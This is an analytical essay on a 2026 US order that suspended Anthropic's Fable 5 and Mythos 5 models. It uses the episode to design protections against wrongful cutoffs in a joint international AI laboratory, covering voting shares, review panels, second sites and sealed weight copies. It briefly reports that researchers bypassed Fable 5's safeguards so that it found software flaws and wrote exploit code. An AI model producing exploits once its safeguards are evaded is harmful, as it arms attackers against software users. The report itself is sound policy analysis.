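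On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop giving either version to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

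Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone that evening, including Americans. Even parts of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, lost Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* quotes him as hoping that the company would fix it and that Fable would then return to general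 release.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor and already known, and said other public models could find those flaws without any bypass. It warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

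According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company later tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the results are right, the order removed a capability that anyone could get elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back with the stricter filter the next day, 19 days after the order.

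### Who got the model back first

Everyone lost and regained access to Fable 5 at the same time, but access to Mythos 5 returned unevenly. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations. Anthropic restored the model to a group of US organisations, while foreign institutions had to wait. ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September, and without the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

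Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that Europe got Mythos 5 on 2 June, lost it ten days later and got it back on 1 July, which conflicts with the other accounts. Mythos 5 did not come out until 9 June, and ENISA was still negotiating when the order arrived, so the agency probably lost the prospect of access rather than a service it was using. The negotiations, which concerned the type and scope of access, also caused part of the later delay. Still, an allied agency waited more than two months longer than American organisations for the same model.

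The order named only the two newest versions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco kept access to the older Mythos Preview. This is mildly encouraging for a state that keeps an older model in reserve, although the next order could just as easily cover older models too.

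### The claim that using a model is an export

The June order departed from the view that hosting a model keeps it out of the reach of export law. On that view, nothing the law controls crosses a border, because the weights stay in the data centre and the user receives only answers.

Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identify two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence for a particular item if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach the military intelligence services of countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The lawyers accept that the models' reported offensive capabilities give this worry some factual basis, but they know of no precedent for using the second power to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever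 the country or purpose.

They also find that the department was, for the first time, treating a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and remote access through an API as a release of that technology. The department's export bureau had said in three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

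No court has ruled on the claim that access is an export, so the US government could use it again. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

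If it holds, hosting a joint laboratory's model in the United States would give the American government a say over each member's use of the model. An order like the one of 12 June would also bar foreign nationals on the laboratory's own staff, such as seconded French or Korean scientists, from using the model they had helped to train.

### From customers to treaty members

Anthropic's foreign customers had a contract with the company, but they had no vote in it, had not paid for the training run, and had no promise from the US government not to interfere with the service. Members of a joint laboratory could have a vote, help pay for training and obtain such a promise. They could also respond to a cutoff by withholding money, staff or chips. The June case therefore does not show that a treaty would fail, because the United States might well be more hesitant to break a formal promise to eight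 allies than it was to give an order to an American company.

It does show how little time there may be to react. Anthropic obeyed within hours, although it disagreed with the order and outside lawyers soon raised serious doubts about its legal basis. The operator of a joint laboratory would face the same choice if its staff were subject to the host state's criminal law. The order also did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that allied users can lose a leading model overnight if the United States wishes.

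In one respect, members could be more exposed than Anthropic's customers were. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so the order also hurt American businesses and agencies, which presumably gave the government a reason to settle quickly. A joint laboratory would know which credentials belong to which government, so it could cut off Portugal, for example, without disrupting service to other members.

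The laboratory could make it harder to cut off a single member by limiting what it knows about who sends each request. It could issue each member a month's supply of anonymous digital tokens, and its servers could accept any valid token without learning which member sent it. Nobody could then identify a member's requests by their credentials, but a state that left would receive no tokens for the following month. Members would have to send their requests through a shared relay to hide their network addresses, and the language or content of a ministry's questions might still reveal where they came from. The tokens would also make misuse harder to trace, so they probably suit routine public services better than cyber work.

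### Threats that nobody carries out

Dennis and colleagues raise the broader objection that sharing the benefits of AI can serve as a tool of coercion. A state that depends on a service has a reason to do what the provider wants. The provider may never have to cut anyone off, since a hint during a trade negotiation could be enough.

A simple calculation shows what makes such a threat effective. If losing access would cost a member C, and the member believes that the provider would carry out the threat with probability p, it is better off giving in to any demand that costs it less than

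p × C.

If a cutoff would cost a member €100 million and refusing a demand carries a 30% chance of one, the member would rationally accept a demand that costs it up to €30 million, even if nobody ever revokes its credentials. Rules that only compensate a member after a cutoff don't lower that figure unless they also reduce the chance of a cutoff or the loss it would cause.

A laboratory can lower p by making a wrongful cutoff hard to order and quick to reverse, or by penalizing whoever orders it. This doesn't weaken the exit clause, because a state that leaves is certain to lose access anyway. Lowering C has a drawback, because a member with a good fallback model has less to fear from a threatened cutoff but also less to lose by leaving.

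A provider can also pressure a member without cutting it off, for instance by giving it a new version later than the others. There is no evidence that anyone withheld Mythos 5.1 from ENISA to put pressure on the EU, and Business Standard reports that the UK's AI Security Institute did not get it either. But an agency that is denied a model cannot easily tell whether the provider is being cautious or applying pressure. A treaty would therefore do better to promise every member the same version on the same day than to promise only "access".

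### The votes needed to punish a member

The likelihood of a wrongful cutoff depends partly on who can vote for one. MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought requires two-thirds of the votes to enforce the project's agreements, and votes are proportional to equity. The United States holds 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% is for sale to other countries and to companies.

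Companies get no votes, so equity that they buy drops out of the count and everybody else's share goes up. The plan also leaves unclear whether the 10 points for countries in good standing carry votes. The American share of the votes is therefore not fixed at 52%:

| Who holds the 23 points for sale | If the 10 reserved points vote | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 52/100 = 52.0% | 52/90 ≈ 57.8% |
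| Companies only | 52/77 ≈ 67.5% | 52/67 ≈ 77.6% |

With companies holding all 23 points, the United States could reach the two-thirds needed to punish a member without any other vote. Its 52 points are enough whenever the voting points total 78 or fewer, because 52 is exactly two-thirds of 78. To prevent this, countries would have to buy more than 1 of the 23 points if the reserved points vote, or more than 11 if they do not.

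The plan is to sell these 23 points in stages. Assuming that unsold equity carries no votes, none of them would count on the first day, and the United States would begin with at least 67.5% of the vote. It could therefore enforce the agreements alone from the start, and would lose that power only if enough countries bought equity.

MacAskill may not have intended this. His summary of the plan also requires at least two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits this condition. If it were included, the United States could punish Germany only if five of the other seven founders agreed, and Germany could block the decision with the support of any three. A state that joined later, such as France, would have less protection because it would not have a founder's vote, and the United States could choose its five partners from the eight other founders.

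Neither version lets the other members act against the United States. Without American votes, they hold at most 48%, so they could not enforce the agreements if the host wrongly cut someone off. Even the safeguard of six founders might not cover a cutoff that the operator calls a security measure. The June 2026 order was of this kind, as it responded to a flaw in the model and accused no user of anything.

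A better rule for cutoffs would give each member one vote instead of weighting votes by equity, exclude the accused member from the vote, and apply to every interruption of one member's service, whatever the operator calls it. The United States might accept this rule even if it insisted on weighted votes for money and training plans. It would give up little that it needs, because the other members should be willing to cut off a member that really is attacking them.

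### Closed grounds and equal treatment

Voting rules matter less if the treaty limits what members can vote for. A closed list of grounds would allow the laboratory to end a member's access for these reasons and no others:

- The member has not paid its contribution for six months after a formal reminder.
- Inspectors have confirmed that it used the model for a purpose the treaty forbids.
- It has passed its access to a state or company that is not entitled to it.
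- Someone has stolen its credentials, in which case the cutoff lasts only until it receives new ones.

A broad fifth ground, such as "the national security of the host state", would make the other four on the list superfluous. The security clauses in CERN's agreements have this weakness. Whoever orders the cutoff would also have to name the ground and describe the evidence. The letter of 12 June would not have met this requirement.

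A flaw in the model needs a separate rule because no member is at fault. If a way past the safeguards makes the model too dangerous to run, it is too dangerous in every country, since criminals in any of them could exploit it. The treaty could require a withdrawal for safety reasons to apply to all members, including the host, and access to return to all of them at the same time. A host would be more hesitant to use safety as a pretext if its own ministries also lost access. Under this rule, American organisations could not have regained the restricted version of June 2026 in June while ENISA waited until September.

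A drawback of the rule is that members differ in how well they protect their credentials and vet their staff, so it may be reasonable to let the most careful resume first. A laboratory could allow for this by publishing the security conditions in advance and letting each member back in as soon as it meets them. RUSI similarly asks companies that now offer different levels of access to say who sets the levels, by which published criteria, and what recourse a user has if it is refused the level it wants.

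### Notice and a review that can keep up

Notice before a cutoff gives a member time to object, pay its debts or switch to another model. Ninety days' notice seems reasonable for an unpaid bill. For confirmed misuse, it would be harmful, because a member that was using the model to break into its partners' networks could continue for another three months. It could also use that time to save the model's answers and train its own model on them.

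In urgent cases, the laboratory needs the power to suspend a member before arguing the case. Each suspension should expire automatically, for example after 14 days, unless an independent panel extends it. The order of 12 June ran "until further notice", and the customers could only wait. With a 14-day limit, it would have lapsed on 26 June unless the government had persuaded the panel that the danger was real.

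Ordinary courts are too slow to review a cutoff. Legion LegalTech's case ended before any judge had ruled on whether the order was lawful. A standing panel with technical staff could move faster, since the main dispute in June was over whether other public models could find the same flaws, which a few engineers could test. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the bypass and given its answer on the evening the order came. A panel would want to hear both sides and run the test itself, but that is unlikely to take months.

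Separate permissions for each use also let the laboratory suspend only a member's cyber unit while the panel deliberates. Anthropic could not make that kind of distinction in June, when even its American customers lost the model.

However, a panel cannot enforce its own rulings, so a ruling in a member's favour helps only if the operator follows it. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. A joint laboratory could require its operator to do the same, so that a small member would not have to fight a great power in court alone. Until the court ruled, though, the operator would probably obey the government that could imprison its managers.

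### A wind-down period and a second site

A wind-down period keeps the service running for a while after the laboratory decides to end it. It resembles notice, but its purpose is to protect people who depend on the member's public services and had no part in the dispute. Ninety days would be enough for many offices to connect their software to a reserve model prepared in advance. The laboratory could limit the wind-down to services such as hospitals, benefits and tax, and cap requests at their earlier level so that the member could not use the time to collect training data.

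A wind-down, like a review, works only if the operator is free to grant it. The June order took effect immediately, and an operator under such an order cannot give anyone a 90-day wind-down. Protecting members against the host state itself requires machines in another country.

A second data centre abroad would have done nothing for Anthropic's customers. The order applied to the company and to foreign nationals anywhere, so a server in Frankfurt under Anthropic's control was as much off limits as one in Virginia. The second site would need the following in place before the dispute began:

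1. an operator that the first host's law does not reach, with staff who are not its citizens;
2. a recent copy of the weights, and enough processors to serve at least the essential services;
3. its own list of valid credentials, which the first site cannot edit;
4. a standing instruction to take over a member's requests when the first site stops answering them without a decision by the members.

Even then, the site would run on American chips and eventually need new ones, so it could get through a dispute lasting months more easily than one lasting years. That may be enough, since the June order lasted less than three weeks.

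A second site creates a problem for the exit clause if its host decides to leave, because the host has a running copy of the model on its soil. The laboratory could require regular approval from several members to keep the servers running, as with the founders' shutdown switches. It could also place the site in a state that depends heavily on the others and is unlikely to leave.

### The nuclear fuel bank as a model

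A member may still fear a cutoff that continues after every procedure has been exhausted. In that case, the treaty could promise the member a copy of the model, which the host could not take back. Governments have solved a similar problem for nuclear fuel. Many countries with nuclear power stations buy enriched uranium from abroad, and a supplier could refuse to deliver for political reasons. If every buyer built its own enrichment plant to guard against this, many more states would be able to make material for bombs.

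The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore keeps a reserve in Kazakhstan. Its Board of Governors approved the idea in December 2010, and the uranium arrived in 2019. The bank holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly one full load for a large reactor. A member state can buy from it if it meets three conditions:

1. Exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply, and it cannot get the fuel on the market, from another state or by any other means.
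2. The IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the Board is not considering any problem with its inspections.
3. It has an agreement in force that puts all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA inspection.

The agency's director general decides whether a request meets the conditions. The buyer pays for the fuel, may use it only in a power station, and may not enrich it further. A supplier therefore gains less by refusing to deliver, and a state under suspicion gets no fuel.

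The conditions would also work well for a joint laboratory. A member would qualify for a copy if it had lost access for 30 days for a reason outside the closed list and could not get a comparable model elsewhere. It would also need to have had no misuse found by inspectors, and to let them check the machines that would run the copy. A state that had left would not qualify, because it would no longer have a right to the service. The panel that reviews cutoffs could decide whether a member qualifies, since it would already know the facts.

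Uranium and weights differ in a way that matters a great deal here. A reactor uses up its fuel within a few years, and the state then has to ask again. A state that receives readable weights has them for good, even if the dispute ends the following week. So a mistake by the panel, or a member that provokes a cutoff in order to collect the weights, would do permanent damage. Suppose the laboratory has 20 members and each has a 1% chance per year of getting the weights through an error or a trick. If the chances are independent, the probability that this happens at least once in ten years is

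1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If a laboratory promised to release readable weights after any wrongful cutoff, at least one member would probably hold the weights within a decade. The promise would also give the host a strong reason not to cut anyone off, because the host would permanently lose control of the model. That deterrent may appeal to a laboratory, but it is risky, because a host that doubts the other members would release the weights may cut a member off anyway. The members would then have to either break their promise or release their most dangerous model.

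The laboratory could place an encrypted copy of the model with each member in advance and leave it inactive. If the panel found that a cutoff was wrongful, the members that hold parts of the key would activate the copy for six months, and the panel could extend this for as long as the cutoff lasted. This avoids much of the conflict between recalling the model quickly and protecting members against interruptions, because a state that leaves cannot open its copy, while a member that was wrongly cut off can have the model back within about a month.

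Under this arrangement, the member has to own suitable servers, keep them idle or use them for other work, and should test them every year. Anyone who broke the hardware protection during the six months would get the weights. If the cutoff came from Washington, the copy would still depend on signatures from Intel and Nvidia. The laboratory could reduce that risk by checking the hardware and storing the necessary certificates beforehand, though a later order to the manufacturers might still interfere with repairs and updates. Even with these weaknesses, a sealed copy seems a better remedy than readable weights for any model the laboratory would not otherwise release.

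### Remedies that make leaving cheaper

Many protections for members strengthen the exit clause. The penalty for leaving is the difference between what a state can expect if it stays and what it has after it leaves. A member that fears a wrongful cutoff expects less from staying, so protections that reduce this fear increase the penalty for leaving.

As an invented example, suppose hosted access is worth €100 million a year more to a state than the best model it could otherwise use. Suppose also that each year there is a 10% chance of a wrongful cutoff that begins on 1 January and, without a remedy, lasts all year. A member can then expect €90 million a year from staying, while a state that leaves gets none of this extra value.

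| Remedy | Expected value of staying | Value after leaving | Penalty for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Closed grounds that halve the risk | 95.0 | 0 | 95.0 |
| Review that restores access after 30 days | 99.2 | 0 | 99.2 |
| Sealed copy, activated after 30 days | 99.2 | 0 | 99.2 |
| 90-day wind-down for members only | 92.5 | 0 | 92.5 |
| 90-day wind-down for leavers too | 92.5 | 24.7 | 67.8 |
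| Weights of a recent model for every member in advance, worth 40 | 94.0 | 40.0 | 54.0 |

All figures are in millions of euros for the first year. The sealed copy and the review give the same result because both restore the service after 30 days. The review depends on the operator obeying it and the copy depends on working hardware, so they would fail in different situations, which gives a laboratory some reason to have both.

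The two remedies that make leaving much easier also give something to the state that leaves. A wind-down does this if it applies to voluntary withdrawal, where it is hardly needed because a government that gives a year's notice can prepare during that year. The treaty should therefore grant a wind-down only when the laboratory ends a member's access, and the wind-down should stop once the panel has confirmed serious misuse. Otherwise, a state that wanted to leave without disrupting its hospitals might break a rule on purpose so that the laboratory would end its access.

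Handing out the weights of a recent model in advance protects members well against threats, but it removes nearly half of the penalty in this example. The result depends on the model's value. If open-weight models are already as good, the figure of 40 drops to almost zero, and so does the harm to the exit clause. A second site has no row of its own because, like the closed grounds, it makes a wrongful cutoff less likely. Only the state that hosts the second site might gain from leaving.

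The example also makes each remedy look more certain than it is. If the host is determined, a laboratory's closed list and panel might not help at all, and its members' position would then be closest to the row for "none". The activated sealed copy and the second site can both work against the host's wishes, which is a reason to put them in place first, even though the legal rules are much easier to write.
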